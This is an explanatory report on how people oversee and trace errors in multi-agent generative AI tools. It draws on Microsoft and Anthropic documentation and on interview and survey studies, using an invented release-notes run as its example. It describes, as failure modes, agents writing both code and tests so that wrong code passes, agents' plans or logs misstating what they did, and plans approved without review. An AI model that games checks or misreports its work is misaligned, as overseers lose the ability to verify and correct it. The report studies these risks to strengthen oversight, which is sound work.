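# Human oversight and transparency in multi-agent generative AI tools: what users and developers need to trace errors and prevent misuse

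## Multi-agent tools and the ways people can oversee them

A multi-agent generative AI tool is software in which several language-model agents, each with its own role, instructions or tools, work on one task and exchange messages. A language model on its own only generates text from text. It becomes an agent when surrounding software carries out what it writes (a search, some code to run, an email to send), feeds the result back and lets it continue. Companies build teams of these agents for ordinary work. *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters* (Naik, Toombs and colleagues, 2025) describes interviews with 13 Microsoft employees whose tools did jobs such as analysing possible phishing emails, automating nurse check-ups and drafting newsletters.

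Someone still has to oversee the work by configuring the agents, monitoring them, checking their output and, where needed, correcting or stopping them. Splitting a task among agents makes this harder, because much of what determines the result is in messages between agents that the user may never read. The interface may even present all the agents as a single assistant.

### How a run works

Release notes are short documents that tell users what changed in a new version of a program. Two of the developers whom Naik and colleagues interviewed had agents converse to write them, and the agents that the group described included summarisers and reviewers. The run below, with four agents and one mistake, is invented but contains nothing unusual.

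A developer asks the tool to publish the notes for version 3.2. The request goes to the orchestrator, the agent or program that divides the task, assigns the parts and decides which agent acts next. It instructs the first agent, the collector, to find every change since the last release. The collector has no direct access to the code, so it issues a tool call, which is a structured request that ordinary software carries out. In this case, the request is a query to the project's code repository. The result is added as text to the collector's context, which is all the text that the model receives as input for its next output. The collector returns a list of changes, and the summariser turns it into a page of prose. One item mentions a bug "first seen in 3.1", and the summariser wrongly heads the page "Version 3.1".

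The reviewer is instructed to check that the page is clear and complete, and passes it. The publisher uses one more tool call to put the page on the company's website, and the orchestrator reports to the developer that the notes are out. This kind of error is called a silent defect because no warning appears and the page passes the only check in the chain.

Whether the reviewer could have caught the error depends partly on what it received. Microsoft's *Understand agent orchestration* describes several ways of connecting agents. In sequential orchestration, each agent passes its output to the next in a fixed order, so a reviewer may see the draft but never the collector's list. In group chat orchestration, the agents, and optionally a person, share one conversation in which a manager picks the next speaker. The list would then have appeared a few messages above the draft. However, when agents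 share everything, a long conversation fills up with search results and logs that most of them do not need.

Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for programmers who build multi-agent systems, offers five patterns for coordinating agents. Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) declared all five stable in July. In the "magentic" pattern, the builder supplies a goal, a manager agent and some specialist agents, and the manager decides how the team works. A person can read a fixed sequence of steps before anything runs, but a manager develops its plan during the run. Afterwards, the plan can be seen only in the trace, which is the step-by-step record of plans, messages, tool calls and results.

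Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, gives its users a similar choice. In Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* the options differ mainly by who coordinates:

- With subagents, one main session hands out side tasks, and each worker returns a summary.
- With a "dynamic workflow", a script holds the plan and can have agents cross-check one another's findings.
- With an agent team, a lead session assigns work to teammates, which also message each other directly.

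Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a team as a lead, teammates, a shared task list and a mailbox for each agent. Each teammate works in its own context window, so what one reads is not automatically available to the others. The feature is experimental and off by default. Once a user turns it on, a team can launch without a request from anyone or a prompt for the user to confirm.

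Microsoft recommends the simplest pattern that meets the need, and Anthropic recommends a single session or subagents over a team for sequential tasks. The release-notes job is entirely sequential, so by that advice it is poorly suited to a full team. Using fewer agents also leaves fewer handovers for a person to inspect.

### Why errors accumulate

Suppose each of the four agents does its part correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. The notes are correct only if all four succeed, and the chance of that is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Over twenty such steps, the chance falls to 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For a twenty-step run to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

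Real agents' errors are not independent, so the share of error-free runs depends on how often the errors occur together. If four agents each make an error in 5% of runs, and a messy repository causes all four to fail in the same runs, 95% of runs are error-free. If no two agents ever fail in the same run, 80% are. Assuming independence gives about 81%, close to the lower limit. For twenty steps with the same error rate, the share can be anywhere from 0% to 95%, so the 36% calculated by assuming independence is less informative.

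Errors can also lead to further errors, as one developer in the study by Naik and colleagues observed of agents that lost track of context. If 95% is each agent's success rate when everything before it was right, 81% of runs are still free of error. Propagation makes the other runs worse and the origin of their errors harder to find. A later agent sometimes repairs an earlier mistake, which multiplying the success rates doesn't account for.

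A reviewing agent is there to make such repairs, so it is misleading to count it as one more step that must succeed. Without it, three steps that each succeed 95% of the time produce a successful run about 86% of the time. If the reviewer catches and corrects four in five of the summariser's errors, the summary is correct after review 99% of the time (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8), and the whole run succeeds about 89% of the time (0.95 × 0.99 × 0.95). The gain is modest because this reviewer doesn't fix changes that the collector missed or a page that the publisher garbled. The reviewer also handles nineteen good drafts for every bad one, so if its "corrections" spoil more than about 4% of the good ones, the run would succeed more often without it.

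This result depends most on the assumed four-in-five catch rate. A reviewer built on the same model as the summariser, and reading the same ambiguous line, may well also mistake 3.1 for the version number. For such mistakes the catch rate drops towards zero and the figure for the run returns to 86%, while the reviewer's approval on the page may falsely reassure a human reader.

An ordinary program that compares the heading with the version number in the repository would catch this mistake every time. Claude Code can run such programs, which Anthropic calls hooks. A hook that runs when an agent marks a task complete can block the completion and send feedback, but someone has to think of the error in advance to write a check for it.

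### What people want to know when the notes are wrong

People discussing this subject use several words almost interchangeably, but the differences between them matter when a customer asks why the page shows 3.1.

Verification is checking whether an output or action is correct. It doesn't require a record of the run, since anyone who knows that today's release is 3.2 can see that the heading is wrong. Even with a complete record, someone still has to compare the number in the heading with the correct one. Accepting the page with the wrong heading would be overreliance, which means accepting an AI output or action that is wrong.

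Traceability is the ability to follow a result back to the agent, step and information that produced it. Here, that means tracing the heading to the summariser, and then to the remark about an old bug. A trace that holds only the agents' outputs shows that the number first appeared in the summariser's draft, but it leaves out what the summariser had received, which is where the cause lies. One of the builders interviewed in *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026) wanted to see what information an agent has at each decision. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for the search for the responsible agent and step. The aim is to find the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. In this run that is the heading, though a manager might reasonably be more concerned that the reviewer's instructions never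 mentioned version numbers.

Transparency is broader and means making a system's workings, limits or actions available to a particular person in a form that person can use. The full log of messages between agents may help the developer but not the colleague who answers customers' emails. She would learn more from one line under the notes stating that agents wrote them and that nobody had checked the version number against the repository.

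Oversight includes decisions made before any error occurs, such as whether the publisher may post without permission, as well as taking the page down afterwards. A person can have every opportunity for oversight and still verify nothing, for instance by approving the page without reading it.

Accountability concerns who must explain a result, correct it and bear the consequences. Even though the reviewing agent passed the page, the company must answer to the customer for the notes, and it will do so badly if it can't reconstruct how they were produced. An audit log is a record kept for this purpose, so that someone can later establish what happened and who or what did it. A trace shown on screen during a run does not automatically become an audit log. In Claude Code's agent teams, for example, the software deletes the team directory, including the mailbox files, when the session ends, according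 to Anthropic's documentation. The session transcripts remain for a period that the user can set, so anyone investigating the wrong heading a few months later would depend on that setting.

### From AI-dominant to user-controlled

How much of this a person does depends on how the builder has set up the run. Arrangements range from AI-dominant, in which agents plan and act largely by themselves and the person sees mainly the result, to user-controlled, in which a person directs the steps and agents assist (Naik and colleagues call the latter AI-assisted).

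*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a finer scale based on the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent and can take over its part at any time. A consultant gives preferences and feedback while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs credentials or needs approval for a consequential action. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

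| Arrangement, from AI-dominant to user-controlled | What the person does | Where the release-notes run stops | Nearest role in the scale by Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | Reads the published notes | Nowhere | Observer |
| Monitoring with interruption | Follows the trace; halts or redirects an agent | Wherever the person steps in | Observer, if an off-switch is the only control; otherwise no exact match |
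| Approval of risky actions | Accepts or rejects certain actions | Before the publisher posts the page | Approver |
| Joint planning | Edits the plan, perhaps takes over some steps | After the orchestrator drafts the plan | Collaborator; consultant, if the person can only comment |
| Step-by-step direction | Decides each step and asks for help with it | After every step | Operator |

A checkpoint is a point at which the run stops until a person has reviewed or approved something. (Among programmers, the word can also mean a saved state from which an interrupted run can resume with no person involved, which is how Microsoft uses it.) Microsoft (2025) describes a design similar to the release-notes case, in which a branch sends the finished text either to automatic publishing or to a human reviewer.

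None of these arrangements guarantees that anyone notices the 3.1. Someone monitoring the run would have to be looking when the draft appears. An approver sees the page just before it goes public but has to think of checking the number; Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of this role. Joint planning helps only if the person adds a step that compares the version with the repository, since the draft can be wrong even when the plan is flawless. Step-by-step direction is the most likely to catch the error, because the person sees the collector's list and then the draft made from it. It also takes the most time, and may take the developer as long as writing the notes herself.

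More user involvement is not always better. Feng and colleagues warn that small errors can compound over many steps when no user intervenes, but they acknowledge that a user who cannot follow very complex material may introduce errors the agent would have avoided.

Their central claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A weak agent that runs all day unattended has more autonomy than a very capable one that must consult its user before every action. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which is roughly what an agent has the means to do. Builders can therefore also control an agent by limiting its permissions. For example, a publisher agent without permission to post can run unsupervised but can't put anything on the website.

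In a multi-agent tool, the "user" of an agent may be another agent, so one run can occupy several places on the scale at once, and the interface labels are not enough to tell which. In Claude Code, for example, a teammate that starts in planning mode sends its finished plan to the lead for approval, and the software approves the plan on arrival, without the lead reviewing it. Anthropic notes that the teammate's edits and commands still go through the usual permission prompts. Individual actions are therefore checked, but a user would be wrong to read "plan approved" as meaning that anything had examined the plan.

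*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts the scale by Feng and colleagues and traces the general idea back to Sheridan and Verplank, who devised ten levels of automation for remote-controlled undersea work. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, including one from 2023 by Morris and colleagues on which autonomy rises as AI becomes more capable. Feng and colleagues want to separate autonomy from capability. The two scales also use "consultant" differently. Morris and colleagues use it for an AI that a person calls in, whereas Feng and colleagues use it for a person whom the agent consults.

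Towards the AI-dominant end, the person's job shrinks to watching for rare mistakes. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating routine work in process plants and flight decks leaves the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails, while removing the daily practice needed to do either. Skills fade with disuse, and so does the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault. She also noted from vigilance studies that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Strauch, in *Ironies of Automation*, a much later review, judged the problem still unresolved. Only part of this applies to office software, since a draft of release notes can wait for attention in a way that a chemical reactor cannot. The argument about knowledge applies better, because a developer who has not put together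 a release in a year is less likely to notice that "3.1" looks wrong.

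## What builders say transparency is for: interview studies

A developer who relies on a multi-agent tool to put releases together depends on what the tool shows her. Naik and colleagues asked people who both build these tools and use them at work what transparency in such a tool means. Some wanted a plain list of what the tool can't do. Others wanted to know what information each agent had at every decision, and a few thought it was too early to show ordinary users this kind of information.

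### Thirteen interviews, four papers

The 13 Microsoft employees were based mainly in the United States and Europe. Eight had technical jobs such as software developer or data scientist, and five had non-technical ones such as product manager or designer. Everyone had built at least a proof of concept. Six used their tools alone and seven with a team.

The recordings come to about nine hours, or 42 minutes a person. Participants walked the interviewer through their tool, explained multi-agent AI in their own words and said what came to mind when they heard the phrase "transparency practices". The researchers then drew a map of the ideas in each person's answers, extracted 89 short labels, or codes, and spent seven weeks discussing how to group them into themes. This is a good way to learn how many different things people mean by "transparency", but it doesn't show how common each meaning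 is, and some of the themes are based on what only one or two people said.

Four papers came out of this work. *Exploring Early Adopters' Use of AI Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Naik, Snellinger and colleagues, 2025) and *Designing with Multi-Agent Generative AI* (Naik, Toombs and colleagues, 2025) describe what the participants built, for purposes including customer support and security. In both, the design priorities are to keep the agents' complexity manageable, make their work transparent and balance their autonomy with human oversight. The 2025 paper on mental models (people's working ideas of how a system operates) and the "Catch-22" paper of June 2026 report what participants said in more detail.

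The four papers almost certainly report a single set of interviews rather than separate studies that confirm one another. The two longer papers give the same number of participants, the same split between technical and non-technical jobs, and the same figures of nine hours, 89 codes and seven weeks. In both, the participant labelled P04 wants to see the agents' exchanges as a group chat or a directed graph, and P06 calls transparency "paramount to creating trust". The two shorter papers also draw on 13 interviews at Microsoft.

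Naik and colleagues never say outright that the four papers share participants, and the overlap is easy to miss because the "Catch-22" paper has a placeholder where the employer's name should be. The recruitment accounts differ in one small detail. The mental-models paper says the researchers first approached 18 people from Reddit and Discord communities, received one reply and left it out, whereas the "Catch-22" paper describes the corresponding group as internal developer communities. That looks more like loose wording than a second sample. Because all four papers draw on the same 13 people, agreement among them is not independent confirmation.

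The first of the papers appeared at a 2025 conference, so its interviews took place in 2025 or earlier. Complaints about agents' mistakes refer to the models of that time, but the findings on what people want to see after something goes wrong are probably less out of date.

### How participants pictured the agents

P09 compared agents to a product manager and an engineer, each bringing their own skills and tools to a shared job, and P05 and P06 also thought of a team of experts. P07 pictured a business with a front office that deals with the customer and a back office that works out of sight. Others used ideas from software. P04 likened good agents to very small functions, each with one input and a predictable output, and P03 suggested building an agent once and reusing it for larger tasks.

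In the mental-models paper, Naik and colleagues present four main analogies: an expert team, two offices, a construction site with a plumber and an electrician, and a personal shopping assistant who deals with several shops. The last three come from P07, a participant with less than a year of professional experience. The expert team is the only analogy that more than one participant used.

Each of these pictures suggests different things to check. In the release-notes run, anyone who thinks of the reviewer as a colleague will assume that it checks the version number, since a human reviewer would probably do so without being told. But the agent was told only to check that the page was clear and complete. The two-office picture does include work the user can't see, but customers don't normally inspect the back office. Thinking of agents as software components encourages builders to test each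 one separately, which is useful, but an agent that passes a test today may answer the same input differently tomorrow.

Naik and colleagues acknowledge this last difficulty. They did not test whether any of the pictures helped people find errors, so the consequences suggested here are guesses.

### Letting agents run or directing them

Some participants were comfortable with AI-dominant work. P06 described agents that each specialised in a task, such as data analysis, and made decisions among themselves. P13 described a system that produced content for several media, including transcripts, summaries and images, with very little human input. P04 and P13 accepted that results would vary from run to run, which Naik and colleagues connect with flexibility and creativity.

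P11 wanted a person to handle the orchestration and worried that agents acting on their own would be too unpredictable for high-stakes work. P02 and P05 also valued deterministic output, where the same input always gives the same result. They preferred to structure the prompts and set the order of the steps themselves.

Much of this disagreement over how predictable agents should be may come from the tasks people had in mind. Variation can be fine in newsletter drafts, but an automated nurse check-up should ask about chest pain every time. We can't tell from the interviews, because Naik and colleagues report no comparison of people's preferences for the same task. P05 and P13 disagreed about predictability and both had agents analyse possible phishing emails, but it isn't clear that either was thinking of that task.

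In their discussion, Naik and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on people's jobs, but their own data fit it poorly. They write that technical users favoured detailed control and wanted to follow the exchanges between agents, while non-technical users preferred guided workflows, simpler oversight and predictable outcomes. But they call P11 a technical user in the text and list P11 as non-technical in the participant table. They cite P03 as an example of technical participants' interest in debugging, but the table lists P03 as non-technical too. P13, who wanted to see every agent's context at every moment, is also listed as non-technical.

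If the table is right, at least three of the five people in non-technical jobs argued for the sort of detail that the paper associates with technical users, while P02 and P05, who wanted predictable results, are both technical. If the text is right about P11, the reported split of eight technical and five non-technical participants is wrong. Either way, the contrast between the two groups deserves little weight. Experience building agents may matter more than job title, since a product manager who has spent weeks working out why an agent went wrong knows what she would have liked to see.

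### The failures they described

P06, a developer, observed that one agent's error can lead to another's, citing invented facts and lost context. Naik and colleagues consider such chains of errors especially serious in AI-dominant set-ups, where nobody looks at the work passed between agents.

P06 and P13 also described loops in which agents kept exchanging messages without making progress until somebody noticed. In the release-notes run, the reviewer might ask for more detail, then for a shorter page, then for more detail again. Each message is reasonable on its own, so a user who reads only a few of them could easily miss the loop. A counter that stops the run after five revisions would catch it.

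P03 and P09 worried about unpredictability, which they said grew with the number of agents. If any agent can speak after any other, ten messages among four agents can come in 4 × 3⁹ = 78,732 different orders. With eight agents, the number is 8 × 7⁹, or about 323 million. A fixed sequence has only one order, which a builder can test in full. When the order isn't fixed, most of the possible orders would never occur, but the builder doesn't know in advance which ones will. Naik and colleagues suggest checkpoints at critical decisions, which give a person a chance to stop a bad sequence but don't reduce the number of possible orders.

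Opacity makes the other three problems hard to find and explain, though it doesn't spoil the work by itself. P06 described many agents as black boxes, and P04 wanted visual tools to help developers see what the agents were doing. Participants said the lack of standard practices made things worse, because agents were hard to fit into the way a team already worked.

All of this evidence comes from the interviewees' memories. The papers don't count how often any failure happened or estimate its impact, so they can't show whether loops, for example, were a weekly problem or something P13 saw only twice.

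### What they wanted to see

The interviewer asked about transparency directly in only one question, but participants kept returning to it when discussing motives, limitations and everyday work. The table lists their main requests, and the last column applies each to the release notes with the wrong version number.

| Request | Who made it | What it would have shown about the wrong heading |
|---|---|---|
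| A statement of what the tool can't do | P02, P08 | That nothing checks version numbers, if the builder had thought to say so |
| Each agent's context | P13 | The remark about an old bug, as the summariser received it |
| The agents' exchanges as a chat or diagram | P04, P09, P10 | The draft on its way from the summariser to the reviewer |
| An audit log | P10, P11 | The step at which "3.1" first appeared |
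| Fact checkers and measures of bias | P13 | The mismatch, if the checker had access to the repository |
| Models and code that others can rerun | P01 | Whether the mistake tends to recur |
| Tracing of how agents use data | P07 | The collector's list as the source of the draft |

P08 observed that companies usually list what a product can do and very rarely what it can't. P02 thought users didn't know a tool's limits. Disclosing limits is probably the easiest request in the table to meet, because it requires no record of any run. But builders can only disclose limits they know about, and a builder who had thought of version numbers would probably have added a check for them.

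Participants disagreed about how to display the agents' exchanges. P04 thought the display should follow the way the agents work, with a scrollable group chat for agents that converse and a directed graph (boxes joined by arrows) for a business process. P09 imagined something like the diagrams programmers draw to show how parts of a program depend on each other. P06 objected that an interface need not be a chat just because the agents talk to one another, and suggested voice as an alternative. P10 complained that agents "talk a lot", which makes them hard to follow, and wanted to jump to different parts of the conversation. A diagram would have helped P10 find the summariser's step quickly, but someone would still have to open the draft and read the heading.

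P11 wanted to know what information the agents fetched and why, how they picked a tool and why, and in what order they interacted. What the agents did and in what order is relatively easy to supply, since ordinary software carries out the tool calls and can record them exactly. Reasons are harder to supply because an agent's explanation is itself generated text and may not describe what actually led to the choice. Naik and colleagues treat actions and reasons as parts of the same audit trail, although a log could record every action accurately and still give misleading reasons.

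Other requests were closer to verification than to traceability. P13 wanted measures that would show, for instance, whether a non-fiction generator produced only stories about men. P01 had tried displaying the model's estimate of its own confidence, and had considered letting users hide replies below a chosen percentage. That filter would work only if the estimates were accurate, meaning that about 90% of the replies marked 90% were right. A summariser that misread "3.1" might still give its reply a high estimate.

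For P01, transparency also meant publishing the models, the code and a package for reproducing the results. This would let outsiders test whether the system works as well as its builder claims. It is less useful for explaining a mistake in a particular page of release notes, because a second run with the same code may not repeat it. To explain that mistake, the company needs the log of the original run.

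P07 was thinking about agents that work with confidential documents, where a trace could help detect a leak. For example, the collector might read a private report about a security hole, and the summariser might include the details in notes meant for the public. Every sentence in the notes may be true, so a fact checker would pass them. Only someone who can see where the information came from, and knows that it was private, will recognise the problem.

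*Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* (Yurrita, Dell’Anna and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for these requests from outside Microsoft. Its guidelines were based on a workshop with 15 experts and a review of 93 empirical papers, then revised after a study with ten more experts. Several of the final 24 resemble what the builders asked for. Under these guidelines, an agent should tell its teammates what it can and can't do, data sources and signs of uncertainty should be provided, teammates should be able to follow the work as it happens, and the organisation should audit the team periodically.

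The two groups of researchers worked with different people, but their ideas share a source. Yurrita and colleagues gave their workshop participants an earlier set of guidelines for human-AI interaction as a starting point, and Mihaela Vorvoreanu helped write both those guidelines and the "Catch-22" paper. The workshop used a video of OpenAI's Operator, a web agent that does tasks for a user, as its example, so it provides little evidence about whether people want to see messages between agents.

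### Three audiences

Naik and colleagues sort the requests by audience. Developers need to find and fix faults, so they want full logs, agents' contexts and code they can rerun. Users need to understand what the tool is for and whether to rely on a result, so participants suggested summaries, clear displays and statements of the tool's limits. The third audience is people responsible for governance, inside or outside a company, who have to establish that the company follows the law and its own rules. They need to know where data came from, what agents did with it and who might be affected.

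For this third group, P09 pointed to model cards, short documents that describe a model's training data, intended uses and known weaknesses. P08 wanted disclosure from the start of development and wanted it to cover whom the system affects. A model card might help a compliance officer decide whether the company should have used that model for the job, but it would not have helped anyone find the mistake in the release notes, because it describes the model rather than the run.

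The framework is most useful for showing where the needs of users, developers and auditors conflict. A log detailed enough for a developer can overwhelm a user, and a summary simple enough for a user may leave out what an auditor needs. Naik and colleagues suggest providing the information in layers. Designers of a multi-agent tool would then have to decide who writes the top layer. If another agent summarises the log for the user, it can make mistakes too, and the user has even less chance of noticing them. In the release-notes run, the orchestrator correctly reported that the notes were out, but its report was incomplete.

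P07's example points to another conflict between keeping records and protecting data. A log that proves an agent passed on a confidential document may well contain the document's text. Anyone who can read the log can then read that text, including developers who had no access to the original. Leaving the text out avoids this but may make it impossible to establish what leaked. The company could restrict access to the full log and show developers a version without the sensitive passages, but someone would first have to decide which passages are sensitive.

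There is also some tension over whether transparency should raise or lower a user's trust. P05 and P06 spoke of building trust, but P02's list of limits would rightly reduce it in some situations. A developer who sees a tidy diagram of four agents, including one labelled "reviewer", may trust the notes more than she should. Naik and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations increased overreliance, but when discussing user-focused transparency they still describe trust mainly as something to gain.

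### Proof first, transparency later

Naik and colleagues also distinguish proactive from reactive transparency. Proactive transparency is provided before anything goes wrong, for example through a published model card or an explanation built into the interface. Reactive transparency is a response to a failure or a surprise. Participant P11 thought transparency was usually reactive, since developers tend to start thinking about it "when things don't go as expected".

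P06 saw a "catch-22" in this. People considering a multi-agent tool first want proof that it works, so transparency is not their main concern. Once the organisation depends on the tool, transparency becomes a requirement, because nobody can keep a system in their business for long without being able to explain what it does. The builder therefore has little reason to invest in transparency at the beginning, when it would be easiest to design in, and has to add it later, when people already rely on the tool.

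This is a problem of timing, and a determined builder could avoid it by doing the work before anyone asks. It becomes circular if proving that the tool works also depends on transparency. P06 also said that users "have to see what the system's doing", though for some tasks they don't, because anyone can check a finished total against the receipts. A convincing page of release notes is weaker proof, since the page with the wrong heading would have impressed most people in a demonstration. To be sure that the tool works, the buyer would need to know how it produced the page, but she hasn't yet thought to ask for that information.

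The catch-22 gave the 2026 paper its title, but the evidence for it is thin. Naik and colleagues attribute the idea to P06 alone and mostly paraphrase it, quoting only a few words, so a reader can't tell how much of the reasoning was P06's. The two longer papers also give different versions of P06's remark about trust. In the 2025 version, users are more likely to trust a system if they can see and understand what it does. In the 2026 version, the first thing users would say is "prove it". The catch-22 depends on this demand for proof, which is missing from the earlier quotation. The idea is plausible, but thirteen interviews at one company can't establish it. Researchers could easily investigate it by asking companies what they required before and after they adopted a tool.

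Naik and colleagues recommend that every system have some proactive measures and a way to investigate failures afterwards, and this advice doesn't depend on whether P06 was right. Investigating a failure requires a record made during the run, because running the agents again may produce something different. A builder short of time could therefore store logs from the first day and add displays later, as long as she has decided who may read the logs.

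### What people who don't build agents add

The 13 participants were builders, so everything they said about ordinary users is second-hand. P05 says that users need a clear account of how the system works and its pros and cons, and P03 says that it is too early for user-facing transparency, but both are guessing what other people need. The participants did use their own tools, but someone who wrote the reviewer's instructions already knows that they don't mention version numbers, so the interface could leave out a lot before that person noticed.

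For *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build products with it and 56 who work on AI policy. Only 28% of the users said that current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of the builders and 49% of the policy group. With random samples of these sizes, the margin of error on the 25-point difference between users and builders would be about 12 points. The samples were not random (most users and builders came from an online platform that pays research participants), but the difference is large enough to take seriously. The survey covered generative AI in general and did not focus on multi-agent tools.

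The three groups had similar ideas of what transparency should achieve, above all accuracy and privacy. This is compatible with the framework by Naik and colleagues, in which each audience needs something different. A developer and a customer may both want the version number to be right, even though the developer needs a log and the customer needs a warning. Smith and colleagues also found that priorities shifted with the situation, so a person's role explains only part of what they want to see.

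The researchers then compared how important people considered each of 13 features with how many thought a tool they used offered it. The gaps were much larger for users than for builders. This calculation leaves out everyone who was unsure whether a feature existed, which probably matters more for users, who are less likely to know where to look. Suppose a feature scores 75 out of 100 for importance, and of 200 people, 60 say their tool has it, 40 say it doesn't and 100 don't know. Availability then counts as 60% and the gap is 15 points. If the calculation included the people who don't know, availability would be 30% and the gap would be 45 points.

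Smith and colleagues also held a focus group with 20 users, who discussed what they wanted from transparency, read three stories in which generative AI had produced misleading results and voted for the features they would have liked. The researchers chose these users at random, but only from survey participants who had volunteered to help design transparency tools, so people with little interest in the subject were unlikely to be included.

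The 13 features in the survey include labels that disclose the use of AI, plain-language explanations, signs of confidence, citations and independent audits, but no record of what an AI system did during a task, such as a trace or a view of messages between agents. The survey therefore can't show whether ordinary users would want the step-by-step log that P10 asked for, or whether P03 was right to reserve such records for developers.

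Some users may not want to see how a tool works. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) sets out reasons for and against letting users see system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a chatbot before the user types anything. A user may want to know what the chatbot is not allowed to do, or whether its instructions conflict with her values. But she may prefer to judge the answers for herself, or may just want the chatbot to work, much as P06 expected of people choosing a tool. More disclosure might even reduce her confidence, which would be good if she had been overconfident. Another reason against is that compliance is the company's responsibility, not something the user should have to monitor. On that view, an audit log is useful only if someone at the company reads it.

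## How people oversee agents at work: interviews, surveys and usage data

Even developers who use agents every week rarely read the log while an agent is working. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 such developers in July and August 2025. Most never made a point of following an agent's reasoning during a run. They put far more effort into preparing the task and reviewing the result.

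Thirteen of the 17 participants had at least seven years of programming experience. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The researchers had trouble recruiting elsewhere because confidentiality agreements made developers at other firms reluctant to talk. All the participants used coding agents rather than multi-agent teams, and they mostly gave the agents small tasks.

### Before, during and after a run

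Dhanorkar and colleagues divide oversight into a priori control, co-planning, real-time monitoring and post hoc review. The researchers acknowledge that this division partly reflects their interview questions, which covered what people did before, during and after a run.

A priori control means setting limits before giving the agent a task. One developer kept a "deny list" of things the agent must never delete. Another constantly revised a file of standing instructions in the project's repository. Others kept the default settings, and one used agents that a different team had configured. Several felt they had little control over what an agent did. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this is partly because most of them relied on prompts and neglected the standing instructions.

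In co-planning, the developer and the agent work out the approach together. Participants revised draft plans, split large tasks into pieces they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code themselves. They found it hard to judge how much detail an agent needed. One gave the example of planning a trip from X to Y with a break at T. An agent given only those instructions will write code for exactly that trip, whereas an experienced programmer would let the length of the break vary.

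Few people monitored agents in real time, and those who did mostly skimmed. They became suspicious when a run took unusually long or a conversation went on for too many turns. Correcting an agent midway often failed, so one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that people skipped monitoring because small tasks finish quickly. If so, skipping it may not suit a team of agents that works for an hour.

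Participants talked most about post hoc review. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues' decisions would depend on knowing exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. Review was slow because the developers had not written the code themselves. They also had to start the review again after every correction, since the agent might have changed something else.

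### Shortcuts in review

Participants used four shortcuts to save time. Several treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, including one who had learned from experience that an agent can make an important technical decision and forget it a few hours later. Agents can also go wrong while following their plan, as they did in the release-notes run.

Participants also treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct. Test results are much quicker to read than code, but they are reliable only if the tests check the right things. If an agent misunderstands the request and writes both the code and the tests, the code may pass even though it does the wrong thing. One participant proposed that people take full responsibility for the tests and stop reading the code. This would still take work, because someone would have to think of every case that matters.

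The third shortcut was skimming. One developer looked over the names of new functions and asked the agent about any that seemed unnecessary, and another had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through the program. Either check could reveal a missing component, but a wrong number inside a component would be easy to overlook.

People trusted agents more in areas they didn't know. One person shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after checking every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when the answers matched. Agreement between agents, like a reviewing agent's approval, is weaker evidence if both agents are built on the same model.

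Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that these shortcuts are necessary adaptations, not laziness, and that developers want oversight to be efficient rather than perfect. This is reasonable, since reading every line can take longer than writing it, but the researchers didn't measure how many errors each shortcut let through. The only evidence that the review was good enough is the developers' own opinion. Developers can sensibly check a prototype less carefully than a payment system, but trusting an agent because they don't know the programming language is harder to defend, since that is when a mistake is most likely to look correct to them.

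### Supervising several agents at once

Monitoring is harder to skip when several agents are working. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers at one research organisation, half of them PhD interns, who regularly ran several coding sessions in parallel. Eight of them usually ran three sessions at once. Each developer's maximum was between three and eight, although one also described sending small jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. Participants estimated that parallel sessions accounted for 45% of their coding.

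These sessions didn't exchange messages, so they were not a multi-agent tool. Each developer had to act as the orchestrator, and all 14 found this a burden. One returned to a window and could not remember what they had asked the agent there to do.

Long and colleagues identified five practices: planning, isolating, logging, observing and triaging. When planning, developers chose one main task to follow closely and others to check later. Eleven isolated the sessions by dividing the work so that agents would not touch each other's output. Seven kept written logs of decisions and results, which they could also give to the next session as context. Ten observed the agents by arranging their screens so that they could see every session at a glance. When triaging, developers worked out which session needed attention first.

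Even so, participants most reliably missed agents' questions and errors, which need an immediate response. They would return to a session and find that it had been waiting for an answer, which mostly wastes time. A silent defect is worse because it produces none of the signals that participants watched for: completion, a question, an error or an unexpected delay. The session that wrote "Version 3.1" would appear as completed, and the developer would move on to whichever agent was stuck.

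One participant read the agent's logs but not the code. This is like treating a plan as proof of what happened, except that the agent writes the log afterwards. A log of decisions helps a developer resume the work, but if the agent misunderstood the task, its log may well repeat the misunderstanding.

Long and colleagues then built a tool with a planning screen, automatic logs and a dashboard that highlights agents waiting for input. In a test, 16 developers completed tickets (small programming jobs) 63% faster with the tool and supervised about one more agent at peak. They didn't report significantly more control or greater success in redirecting agents. The test was too small to rule out a modest improvement, but the result makes sense because the dashboard shows which agents need attention, and developers still have to work out whether the agents' code is right.

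### Agents in production

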